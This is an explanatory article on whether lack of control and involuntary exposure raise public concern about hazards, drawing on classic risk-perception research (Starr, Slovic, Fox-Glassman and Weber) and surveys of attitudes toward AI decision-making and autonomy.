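# Loss of control and involuntary exposure as sources of dread about AI

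## What control, choice and dread mean in research on risk

Risk perception is the study of how people judge hazards and why their judgments often differ from estimates of the likely harm. Researchers have long suspected that these judgments are strongly affected by whether anyone can control the hazard and whether the people exposed to it chose to be. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises both issues. Some people fear that AI systems will act in ways nobody can stop, and many people encounter AI without having a say in its use, such as at a benefits office.

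Suppose someone uses an AI tool at home to work out which benefits they can claim. They chose the tool, and they can ignore its answer or close it. It has a 1 in 100 chance of making a mistake that costs them £500. Now suppose the benefits office uses an AI system to decide the claim without asking the claimant, and the odds and the loss are the same. The expected loss is identical, but many people would probably mind the office's system more. It is hard to establish whether they really would, and why.

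### Expected harm and dread

Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. In both benefits cases it is 0.01 × £500, or £5. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing £5,000 also has an expected harm of £5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), this product is now the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines, and it entered risk analysis through a 1975 study of reactor safety.

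Multiplying the probability of harm by its size leaves out some things that people may reasonably care about. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies equals 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die equals half that, 0.0005. Someone who still prefers the first risk is accepting more expected harm to avoid a disaster, for reasons unrelated to control. This matters for AI because stories about losing control of it tend to end in catastrophe. A fair test of the effect of control has to hold constant both the expected harm and the size of the worst outcome.

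"Dread" ordinarily means strong fear of something to come, but in risk research it is the name for a group of correlated ratings, including lack of control and involuntary exposure. In that sense, the claim that people dread AI because they cannot control it is partly true by definition. The reaction to be explained is better called "concern", meaning how much a hazard worries people or how strongly they oppose it.

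### Control, autonomy and choice

Personal control is a person's belief that they can steer, stop or correct the thing that puts them at risk. Human control is the belief that some human, not necessarily oneself, can do so. An airline passenger has no personal control over the flight but trusts that the pilot controls it. Either belief can be mistaken.

People also differ in whose control they have in mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that it is always relative to who has it and at what level. A company may be in control when its customers are not, and humanity as a whole could lose control of things it cares about while individuals still run their own affairs. Much writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that humans can no longer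 constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues point out that people can also lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts. Answers to a survey question about "losing control of AI" could reflect any of these worries.

AI autonomy is the degree to which a machine sets its course and acts without a human directing each step. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat it as a design decision. They imagine an AI agent (software that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code) that is asked for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. The tools and the request stay the same, but the user's role changes between operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, a consultant comments on a plan that the agent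 then carries out, and an observer only watches.

Autonomy is separate from capability, which is how well an agent performs, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also distinguishes the two. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Experiments can easily blur this distinction, because participants who read that a system is "highly autonomous" may assume it is also more powerful or more competent, and either assumption changes the harm they expect.

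The EU AI Act, as quoted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025), describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The everyday meaning is richer, and closer to having a mind of one's own than to acting without human approval. When Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to rank the capacities that go with autonomy, in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, free will, self-control and changing one's own goals were among the core ones.

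Involuntary exposure means facing a risk one did not choose and cannot easily avoid. It comes in degrees, since people can often avoid a risk by giving something up, as when a job seeker avoids AI screening by not applying for a job.

Two British benefits show that control, choice and potential loss can vary separately. For Employment and Support Allowance, which supports people whose illness or disability limits their work, an AI tool matches the conditions a claimant enters to the closest entries on a central list. A human agent then reviews the case and makes the final decision, according to Big Issue. GB News' *DWP explains how new AI tool will make decisions* reports that the tool has handled more than 780,000 cases since July 2020, and that the department insists its agents do not simply accept the result. The claimant has little personal control, but by the department's account a human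 does have control. For Scottish Child Payment, a computer checks the claim against the award criteria and, if it meets them, makes the award with no human involved. The Scottish government's *Automated decision making*, on mygov.scot, states that the agency automates only decisions that favour the claimant and that the system hands off the rest. The claimant did not choose this method and no human makes the individual decision, but the claimant has little to lose.

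| Case | Personal control | Human control | AI autonomy | Involuntary exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline passenger | None | Yes, the pilot's | Low | No |
| User of an AI tool that only answers questions | High | Yes, the user's | Low | No |
| User who sets an agent a task and watches | Some, if there is a way to stop it | Yes, on the same condition | High | No |
| Claimant of Employment and Support Allowance | Little | Yes, the official's | Low | Yes |
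| Claimant awarded Scottish Child Payment | Little | None in the single decision | Acts alone, on fixed criteria | Yes |
| Pedestrian near a driverless car | Little | Little or none at that moment | High | Yes |

### One claim and three readings

The claim to test is that less control or less choice raises concern when expected harm is held fixed. Control and choice need separate tests because they may have opposite effects. In *Unpacking perceived control in risk perception*, Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007) distinguished control over a risk's outcome from control over exposure to it, using risks such as ecstasy use and unsafe sex. Control over the outcome lowered perceived risk, but choosing the exposure raised it, contrary to the claim. The researchers attribute the increase to anticipated regret, as people imagine blaming themselves for a risk they took freely. The finding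 concerns perceived risk in personal conduct and may not apply to an agency's computer system, but it is a good reason to treat lack of control and lack of choice as separate factors.

If a study does find more concern where control or choice is low, there are at least three ways to read it.

On the prediction reading, low control worries people only because it gives them reason to expect more harm. A machine that nobody can stop will do more damage once it goes wrong, so people who worry about it are estimating harm in the ordinary way, though their estimates may be too pessimistic.

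On the weighting reading, people expect the same harm but count it more heavily when they can't control it or didn't choose it. Sunstein (1997), in *Bad Deaths*, presented evidence that people will pay a premium to avoid deaths that are especially dreaded, uncontrollable, involuntary and inequitably distributed. He doubted that all of these judgments should guide policy. He argued that few causes of death are entirely uncontrollable or involuntary, and that the real issue is how much it costs to control them. For example, people can escape city air by moving away, but at a cost.

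Economists measure such premiums with the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their own chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The figure may be higher for a dreaded cause because people weigh that kind of death more heavily, or because they think they are more likely to die that way. Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Dread risks*, set out to estimate the separate effects of dread and personal risk on this figure. Separating them is necessary to tell whether people weigh dreaded deaths more heavily.

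On the imposition reading, exposing someone to a risk without their consent is objectionable whatever the size of the risk, because it infringes their rights. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how low the probability of a rights-violating harm could be and still violate the person's rights. An absolute right not to be exposed to risk would forbid driving in any town where other people live. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore suggests a right that other considerations can override, for instance where people exchange risks and benefits on fair terms, as drivers do. It is hard to say when the right is overridden. Nozick thought a minimum probability would not work in a moral tradition that counts the theft of a penny as a violation. These arguments don't show what the public believes, but ordinary people may well hold some version of the view.

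### How to tell the readings apart

If *p* is the probability a person assigns to a harm and *s* is its severity, each reading gives a different formula for concern. On the prediction reading, concern is *p* × *s*, and low control raises *p* or *s*. On the weighting reading, it is *w* × *p* × *s*, where *w* is greater than 1 for uncontrolled or unchosen hazards. On the imposition reading, it is *p* × *s* + *k*, where *k* is a fixed objection to exposure without consent.

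In the benefits office example, where expected harm is £5, concern comes to £10 whether the harm is weighted by *w* = 2 or a fixed *k* = £5 is added for imposition. A study at a single level of harm therefore cannot distinguish the two explanations. If the system were ten times safer, expected harm would fall to 50p. Weighting would then give £1, only 50p more than the expected harm, while imposition would give £5.50, still £5 more. Real ratings of concern will be less neat, but researchers can test whether the gap shrinks as the harm shrinks or persists when there is almost nothing to fear. Asking for people's consent should also remove an objection to imposition, but giving somebody else a stop button should not.

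If the prediction reading is right, the gap should disappear among people who accept that the controlled and uncontrolled systems are equally dangerous. Telling participants that the odds are equal is not enough, because they may not believe it. Asking them how "risky" each system is doesn't show whether they believe it, because their ratings can mix an estimate of harm with a dislike of the hazard.

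People's stated reasons are also a weak guide to why they oppose AI. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of four studies, between 6% and 44% of Americans opposed AI outright, depending on the use. Most of these opponents gave answers that did not depend on the consequences or on how much AI was used, yet they typically defended their opposition in practical terms. In a later task where AI was useful, people one standard deviation higher in moral opposition used it 42% less. This is evidence that some resistance does not follow expected harm. It is weaker evidence that people object to having AI imposed on them, because a person can think AI is wrong even for those who choose it.

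Survey wording can also influence what a study finds. *Beyond Killer Robots (2026)*, a nine-country study of military AI, measured principled opposition with statements such as the claim that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. According to the study, these items are less suited to detecting opposition that depends on outcomes. Detecting that kind of opposition would require questions that vary expected performance, civilian harm or legality.

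### Effect sizes and mediation

Experiments on these questions often report their results as an effect size called *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. Pauketat and colleagues ran a vignette experiment, in which people read different versions of a short description and answer the same questions. They randomly gave 254 American adults one of two descriptions of Corion, a fictional AI assistant that either could or could not act independently. Readers of the autonomous version rated the harm that AI might do about half a point higher on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.28). Assuming the usual bell-shaped spread of answers, a random reader of that version would give a higher harm rating than a random reader of the other version about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the description made no difference.

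A common rule of thumb treats an effect size of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, although *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* warns that these values are arbitrary. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* gives lower benchmarks of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.65, based on actual results in social psychology. The Corion effect is modest on either scale, and the description had no significant effect on support for banning advanced AI, even though it raised ratings of Corion's autonomy from about 12 to 75 out of 100. The design did not hold expected harm fixed, and a rating of AI's harmfulness is close to a rating of expected harm, so the result fits the prediction reading well.

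In mediation, one variable affects another through a third, called the mediator. On the prediction reading, a description of an uncontrolled AI makes people expect more harm, and that expectation makes them more concerned, so expected harm is the mediator. In the simplest case, analysts estimate the two steps and multiply them. Suppose the description raises expected harm by 1 point, and each extra point of expected harm goes with 0.4 points more concern. Expected harm then accounts for 0.4 points of the effect. If the description raised concern by 0.5 points in all, weighting or imposition could explain the remaining 0.1.

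The step from expected harm to concern is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers can randomly assign the description, but, as *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains, they usually cannot assign the mediator, which here is expected harm. An anxious participant may give high ratings for both harm and concern without one causing the other. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* examined a medical trial in which a moderate amount of such confounding would have reduced the mediated effect to zero. In a stronger design, researchers give every participant the same stated odds and severity of harm, vary only control or choice, and then check whether participants believed the numbers.

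## Studies of other hazards: control and choice before AI

The idea that people dread what they cannot control comes largely from early research on hazards such as skiing, handguns and nuclear power. The first studies used accident statistics and later ones used questionnaires, but they did not hold expected harm fixed.

### Starr's factor of 1,000

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, used public records to estimate how much risk Americans accept. He assumed that society had, by trial and error, reached a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, the death rate from a long-established activity is one that people accept. In this approach, called the revealed preference method, researchers infer what people want from what they do.

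Starr estimated each activity's risk of death and its average yearly benefit in dollars per person, then plotted one against the other. Voluntary and involuntary activities lay along separate curves. Starr concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of skiing, roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. On both curves, accepted risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk from an activity with twice the benefit.

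Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tested these results on Starr's own data. They used a computer to fit the best curve to each set of points. They also dropped one of the four involuntary points, natural hazards, because Starr had given it no benefit and placed it arbitrarily along the benefit axis. In the new fits, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to roughly the sixth power for the three remaining involuntary ones, rather than with the cube of benefit for both.

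With these exponents, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk changes with the level of benefit. It would be constant if both curves were cubes, but with powers of 1.8 and 6 it falls in inverse proportion to the benefit raised to the power of 4.2. If the ratio is 1,000 at some modest benefit, it is about 54 at twice that benefit and about 3 at four times. The curves cross at a little over five times, and beyond that point people would seem to accept more risk from involuntary activities than from voluntary ones. Otway and Cohen did not propose a better ratio, and thought any figure drawn from these data would be speculative.

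Otway and Cohen did not trust their own curves either, because with so few points, changing one can move the whole curve. Starr had valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, based on the national income that would be lost without it. They noted that the entire output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries came to only about $100 per person. On a cubic curve, a tenfold change in benefit goes with a thousandfold change in accepted risk. Using the lower figure would therefore move electricity from Starr's involuntary curve to his voluntary one.

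Starr had also found a cubic relationship between miners' wages and their accident rates. But most of a miner's wage pays for the work, not the danger. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as pay for the basic job, the rest rose roughly in a straight line with the risk.

More fundamentally, a death rate does not show that people decided to accept the risk. Car travel in the United States grew about sevenfold while people's real disposable income grew about fourfold, so many of the new drivers may have started driving simply because they could now afford a car. People also act on the risks they perceive, which accident records do not show. Otway and Cohen still believed that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure affect which risks people accept. They objected to putting a number on this effect, and they acknowledged that Starr had attached proper caveats to the figures.

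### The 1978 questionnaire

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept, an approach known as expressed preference. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation whose members the researchers described as generally liberal and environmentally minded. The study became the model for the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate hazards on many characteristics and researchers look for patterns in the ratings. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with almost the same wording and presented the old and new results side by side.

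The participants considered 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, handguns, surgery, vaccinations and nuclear power. Some judged each item's benefit to society, and others judged the risk of dying from it. The least risky item scored 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky scored 20. Everyone then decided whether each item's present risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. They could also say that it could be riskier. Dividing the judged risk by this adjustment gives the acceptable risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the exercise, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and had to become 7.9 times safer, so their acceptable risk was 6.3. Researchers have since asked about the acceptable risk of self-driving cars.

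Finally, the participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics:

- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how precisely the people exposed know the risk
- how precisely science knows it
- how far a person exposed to it can control it
- whether it is new or familiar
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
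- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The control question was how far "you, by personal skill or diligence" could avoid death or serious injury. This measures personal control, so someone could give a low score while completely trusting the pilot or surgeon. The scale therefore provides little information about the fear that no human can stop a machine.

Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that can account for the correlations. Each rating has a loading on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, which indicates how closely the two are related. Two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the 1978 ratings. The larger one (59%) mainly separated new and poorly understood hazards from familiar ones. The other (21%) reflected how deadly and dreaded a hazard was. Later writers call them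 "unknown risk" and "dread risk".

In the 1978 study, involuntariness and lack of control both belonged to the unknown factor. Involuntariness loaded 0.89 on that factor and only 0.03 on the dread factor. Neither characteristic predicted how risky people thought a hazard was, with correlations of 0.08 for involuntariness and −0.04 for controllability. Only gut-level dread (0.64) and the likelihood of death correlated significantly with judged risk.

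Together with perceived benefit, the two factors did help predict how much risk people would accept. If low control and lack of choice make a hazard less acceptable without making it seem more dangerous, that fits the weighting or imposition readings better than the prediction reading. However, the unknown factor combined involuntariness and lack of control with newness, delay and ignorance of the risk, so the analysis could not show which of them made people less willing to accept a hazard.

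### The map of hazards and the number of deaths

Later studies used longer lists of hazards and characteristics. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, maps hazards using 18 characteristics, with dread on one axis and the unknown on the other. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) made the map famous. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology are both dreaded and unknown. Nerve gas and large dams are dreaded but better known. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are unknown but not much dreaded, and bicycles and power mowers are neither.

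On this map, the dread factor includes involuntariness and lack of control, along with catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, unfair distribution and danger to future generations. The higher a hazard scored on this factor, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk judgments were much less closely related to a hazard's position on the map and tended to follow expected annual deaths.

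Lay people's risk judgments departed from the number of deaths most clearly for nuclear power. League members and students ranked it the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th. League members ranked X-rays 22nd, while experts ranked them 7th. *Rating the Risks*, by the same three researchers, compares judged risk with the best available estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. Experts' judgments followed the estimates very closely, but lay people's did so only moderately.

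This could mean that lay people care about something other than deaths, or that they are thinking of different deaths. According to *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, League members estimated that nuclear power killed about 20 people in an average year, fewer than the technical estimate of 100. But *Rating the Risks* reports that almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected 100,000. The official reactor safety study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it happening in the next year.

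How often people expected such a year matters a great deal. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that opponents of nuclear power described a serious accident as likely within their lifetime. An accident that kills 100,000 people once in 50 years adds an average of 2,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the League's estimate for a normal year. Someone with those beliefs could rank nuclear power very high by expected harm alone, even if the beliefs are badly wrong. But potential for disaster cannot explain the whole pattern, because it is small for most of the 30 hazards.

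People also often misjudge how many deaths everyday causes produce. College students and League members who judged 41 causes overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, but stroke killed about 11 times as many. Their estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths that two newspapers reported. Slovic and colleagues attribute many of the errors to how easily people recall dramatic deaths. A gap between judged risk and recorded deaths is weak evidence that people are reacting to lack of control, because they may have the numbers wrong.

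Control could contribute to those errors. Most drivers consider themselves better than average, and even a poor driver who tailgates makes many trips without a crash. Each safe trip seems to confirm the driver's skill. If this is why people feel safe at the wheel, control reduces the harm they expect, as the prediction reading implies.

In a study that comes closer to the question of control, Slovic and colleagues also asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some were familiar mishaps, such as a bus that skids on ice and kills 27 people. Others suggested that a safety system had failed and might fail again, such as a partial reactor meltdown that kills one. The grief the women attributed to an accident depended on how many people died. How worried they would be and how much effort they thought should go into preventing another depended on what the accident suggested about the future,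 not on the number killed.

In a follow-up, 78 students rated accidents that involved different hazards but each killed only one or two people. Ratings of how far an accident served as a warning correlated at 0.94 with ratings of its seriousness. Signs of failing control can evidently cause great concern even when few people die. The researchers attribute this concern to what people learn from such an accident about harm still to come. On that explanation, the concern is a forecast and need not involve disliking low control for its own sake.

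### The study repeated in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 questionnaire in August 2013 with 83 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They excluded eight people who were clearly not reading the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits, and all rated the nine characteristics. The ranking of the hazards by risk had changed little in 35 years, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies.

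The factors had changed more. The dread factor now accounted for 37% of the variation in the ratings, up from 21%, and the unknown factor for 47%, down from 59%. Involuntariness and lack of control were now closely tied to dread, as these loadings show.

| Characteristic | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
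| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

A loading indicates which ratings go together, not how much each one matters to people, so these results don't show that Americans had come to care more about control and choice. The two groups of participants were also very different, and Fox-Glassman and Weber warn that both samples are too small for a numerical comparison of the factors. Similar studies from the 1980s had already placed involuntariness and lack of control on the dread factor, so the 1978 result may have been unusual.

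The larger dread factor predicted judged risk but did not significantly predict acceptable risk, which was a strange measure in 2013 anyway. Participants rated handguns the riskiest hazard, with a score of 77, yet wanted almost no reduction in that risk. Across all the hazards, the correlation between judged risk and the wish to reduce it was no longer significant, though it had been strong in 1978.

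Fox-Glassman and Weber then used regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. Each extra point of involuntariness went with 10.2 more points of judged risk, as the claim about choice predicts. But each extra point of controllability went with 14.7 more points of judged risk, the opposite of what the claim about control predicts.

| Hazard | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Catastrophic (1–7) | Dreaded (1–7) | Judged risk |
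|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 2.76 | 4.92 | 4.04 | 4.36 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 5.08 | 2.19 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 64 |
| Surgery | 3.99 | 2.71 | 2.28 | 4.58 | 45 |
| Railways | 3.36 | 3.52 | 5.08 | 2.47 | 35 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.88 | 2.68 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 34 |
| Electric power | 4.24 | 4.08 | 3.65 | 2.56 | 33 |
| Skiing | 1.57 | 5.08 | 2.50 | 2.24 | 29 |

Participants rated handguns as fairly controllable but still gave them the highest risk score, and smoking showed a similar pattern. A few items like these can strongly affect a regression with nine overlapping characteristics and only 30 hazards. The positive coefficient is therefore poor evidence that control makes hazards seem riskier, but the study does not support the claim that control makes them seem less risky either.

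Dread, however, seems to depend more on control than on choice. People choose to fly but cannot control the plane, and they dread flying. They have less choice about electric power but more control over its dangers, and they dread it much less. Surgery is also dreaded and hard for the patient to control, although it kills people one at a time. The table also gives reason to doubt Starr's categories. He had counted both commercial aviation and motor vehicles as involuntary, but the participants in 2013 placed both on the voluntary side of the scale.

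### Is the link between control and dread circular?

Ratings of control help to define the dread factor, so a hazard that people see as uncontrollable will score higher on it even if nobody is afraid of it. The single question about gut-level dread avoids this problem. Across the 30 hazards in 2013, controllability had a correlation of −0.70 with the answers to that question, so the association between low control and fear does not depend on how the factors are labeled. Involuntariness had a weaker correlation with dread, 0.39, which did not pass the study's strict test of significance.

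In the older data that Slovic and colleagues analysed, judged risk across 30 hazards was almost uncorrelated with controllability (−0.07) and voluntariness (−0.05). The dread factor as a whole predicts judged risk, but these two components do not seem to be the reason. Gut-level dread and deadliness are much likelier explanations, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.71.

### Averages, individuals and the direction of cause

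All of these correlations compare hazards by their average ratings. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that averaging makes the psychometric model look much better than it is. Averaging cancels out most of the noise from individual carelessness or odd use of a scale, and can leave a tidy pattern that describes few of the individuals well.

Slovic and colleagues tested this on ratings from 95 lay people. For each of the 30 hazards, they checked whether the people who rated it as more dreaded, for example, also rated it as riskier. They then averaged the correlations across hazards.

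| Characteristic | Correlation with judged risk, across hazards | Average correlation across people, within a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Controllable | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Catastrophic | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Dreaded | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Likely to be fatal | 0.71 | 0.26 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For dread and judged risk, that share falls from 46% to about 4%. The correlations for control and choice could not fall much because they were close to zero to begin with. Nuclear power was closer to the expected pattern, since people who saw it as more involuntary or less controllable tended to judge it riskier, but the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.14 in size.

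The researchers argue that the low figures understate the truth. Individual answers contain errors that averaging would remove, and if nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, differences in dread cannot explain much about who thinks it risky. They also point to a 1982 study by Gardner and colleagues, which sought out people who disagreed. Its 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and many of the usual relationships appeared among them. This is a fair answer to the claim that the patterns are only a product of averaging, but it does not show that they are strong. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that averaged data probably exaggerate how consistent any one person is.

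Sjöberg also questioned the direction of cause. People may judge a hazard to be risky because they dread it, or they may dread it because they have concluded that it is dangerous. Someone who expects a reactor accident to kill 100,000 people has good reason to dread one. Ratings given in a single sitting cannot separate these two explanations. The same doubt applies to control, since a person who thinks a hazard is very dangerous may infer that nobody has it under control. In the study of invented accidents, the researchers decided what each accident was like, so the women's worry cannot have shaped the accidents. But the study did not hold future harm fixed, and the accidents were designed to signal future harm.

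### What else involuntary hazards have in common

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argued that an apparent dislike of involuntary risk may really be a dislike of catastrophe and unfairness. People cannot easily opt out of living near a reactor or a chemical plant, but such places can also kill many people at once, and those who bear the risk may get little of the benefit. An opponent of the reactor could object to any of these things. Starr's statistics and the questionnaires both covered hazards that combined several such characteristics.

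The published correlations from 2013 allow a rough check of whether catastrophic potential explains the links between dread and lack of control or choice. A partial correlation estimates how closely two ratings go together when a third is held constant. Holding catastrophic potential constant weakens the correlation between controllability and gut-level dread from −0.70 to about −0.48, and the correlation between involuntariness and dread from 0.39 to about 0.18. Catastrophic potential therefore seems to explain much of the link between dread and lack of choice, and some of the link between dread and lack of control.

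Controllability and involuntariness had a correlation of −0.80 across the hazards, so the correlation of either with dread may partly reflect the other. If involuntariness is held constant, the correlation between controllability and dread stays at about −0.70. If controllability is held constant, involuntary hazards are slightly less dreaded than voluntary ones, which resembles Nordgren and colleagues' finding that choosing a risk can make it seem worse. With only 30 hazards, these figures are very uncertain. They also don't account for unfairness, which was not one of the nine characteristics.

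In the 2013 regression, each extra point of involuntariness went with 15.6 more points of perceived benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that societies are more willing to impose a hazard on everyone when it is very useful, as with electricity and vaccination. Researchers who ask only whether people accept such a hazard could therefore miss a dislike of having no choice, because the benefits make up for it.

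Statistical adjustment can only partly separate the effects of characteristics that overlap this much across hazards. Slovic and colleagues proposed using invented hazards instead. A researcher would write descriptions in which catastrophic potential, dread, scientific uncertainty and other features vary independently, so that a disaster-prone hazard is as likely to be well understood as not, and then ask people how risky or acceptable each hazard is. The same method could separate choice from control. Slovic and colleagues cautioned that some combinations may not exist in reality and may be hard to judge, and that people would be reacting to an abstract profile instead of something they know.

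## Surveys that rate AI risks one characteristic at a time

Researchers who study AI with the psychometric paradigm also rely on invented cases, since many of the harms people worry about have not happened yet. But they have not followed Slovic and colleagues' proposal to vary control, choice and expected harm independently. Their surveys can show which uses of AI people dislike most and which opinions people tend to hold together.

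### Seventy-one things AI might do

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people chosen to resemble the German population. The researchers wrote 71 one-line statements about what AI might do or cause within ten years. Each participant rated 15 of them, picked at random, so about 230 people rated each statement.

Participants judged whether the development would happen, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether they would see it as positive or negative, which the researchers call "value". The researchers also asked about the risk to society, but left those answers out because they correlated so strongly with the answers on personal risk (0.93). All scores run from −100 to +100.

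On average, participants thought the scenarios fairly risky (+35) and rated them somewhat negatively (−20). These averages depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so the differences between scenarios are more informative.

| In ten years, AI ... | Will happen | Risk | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps criminals who misuse it | 68 | 68 | −27 | −66 |
| decides about our death | −33 | 51 | −43 | −51 |
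| determines warfare | 24 | 66 | −23 | −51 |
| makes political decisions | −17 | 63 | −31 | −50 |
| is beyond human control | 18 | 57 | −24 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | 42 | −29 | −43 |
| holds leadership positions at work | −3 | 41 | −6 | −30 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | 34 | 53 | −10 | −29 |
| decides on medical treatments | 30 | 46 | 6 | −15 |
| drives cars independently | 69 | 36 | 22 | 4 |
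| is always subordinate to us at work | −5 | 13 | 16 | 7 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 | 16 |

Loss of human control ranked as the eighth worst scenario for value and the eighth riskiest. Criminal misuse ranked as the worst for value and the riskiest, though humans still control the AI in that scenario.

Participants also gave low scores to scenarios in which AI makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or dismiss (−46), how to settle legal cases (−43) and who gets a loan (−33). They were much less negative about AI that operates machinery, even where lives are at stake, as with self-driving cars (+4) and planes that fly themselves (−7). A use of AI does not seem to be unpopular just because the AI acts independently.

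*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020), a questionnaire on fears about AI, distinguishes AI that only recommends, which leaves a human in control of the process, from AI that decides. Two pairs of scenarios in the German survey roughly follow this distinction. Value ratings were 31 points lower for AI that decides on treatments than for AI that makes diagnoses, and 37 points lower for AI in leadership positions than for AI that is always subordinate at work. But in both pairs, perceived risk was also at least 25 points higher and perceived benefit more than 20 points lower when AI was in charge, so participants may have valued it less simply because they expected it to do more harm and less good.

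When asked to choose one priority for governing AI, 45% of participants picked human control and supervision. Transparency came second with 13%, and only 5% picked robustness and security. People clearly want control, but they may want it because they think it is the best way to prevent harm.

### Benefit, risk and likelihood

Brauner and colleagues used regression to estimate how perceived risk and benefit together relate to value. With the scores written as fractions, so that +50 becomes 0.5, their equation is:

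value = 0.012 − 0.490 × risk + 0.672 × benefit + 0.138 × risk × benefit

The last term was not statistically significant. The equation accounts for 96.5% of the variation in value across the 71 scenarios and gives more weight to benefit than to risk. Sjöberg objected that averages tend to make such patterns look tidier than they are. But comparing individual participants, each averaged over their 15 scenarios, gives a similar result, with coefficients of −0.361 for risk and 0.703 for benefit. Together, risk and benefit account for 82% of the variation.

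If people disliked uncontrolled AI for reasons beyond its perceived risks and benefits, they should rate it lower than the equation predicts. Participants gave loss of human control a value of −46, close to the predicted −45. They gave AI that makes independent decisions −29, slightly better than the predicted −32. Political decisions and hiring also scored slightly better than predicted. Criminal misuse, which is about human wrongdoing, was the scenario with a clear extra penalty, scoring 13 points worse than predicted.

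This is some evidence that people don't have a separate dislike of uncontrolled AI, but that dislike could already be part of their other ratings. Someone who finds it offensive for a machine to make political decisions may call the idea risky and useless without having any particular harm in mind. Perceived risk and benefit had a correlation of −0.52 across the scenarios, which could partly reflect a general feeling for or against each scenario.

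Perceived likelihood had almost no correlation with value (0.05). The researchers did not include it in the regression, but their published correlations suggest that it would have raised the explained variation by only about half a percentage point. This does not show that people ignore probability, and therefore expected harm, when they judge AI, because the question about value told participants to assume that the development would come true. Under that assumption, even someone who cared only about expected harm should have set the development's likelihood aside.

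The likelihood question was also about the scenario, not any resulting injury. Most participants expected self-driving cars to arrive, but the survey did not ask how often they thought the cars would crash or how bad the crashes would be.

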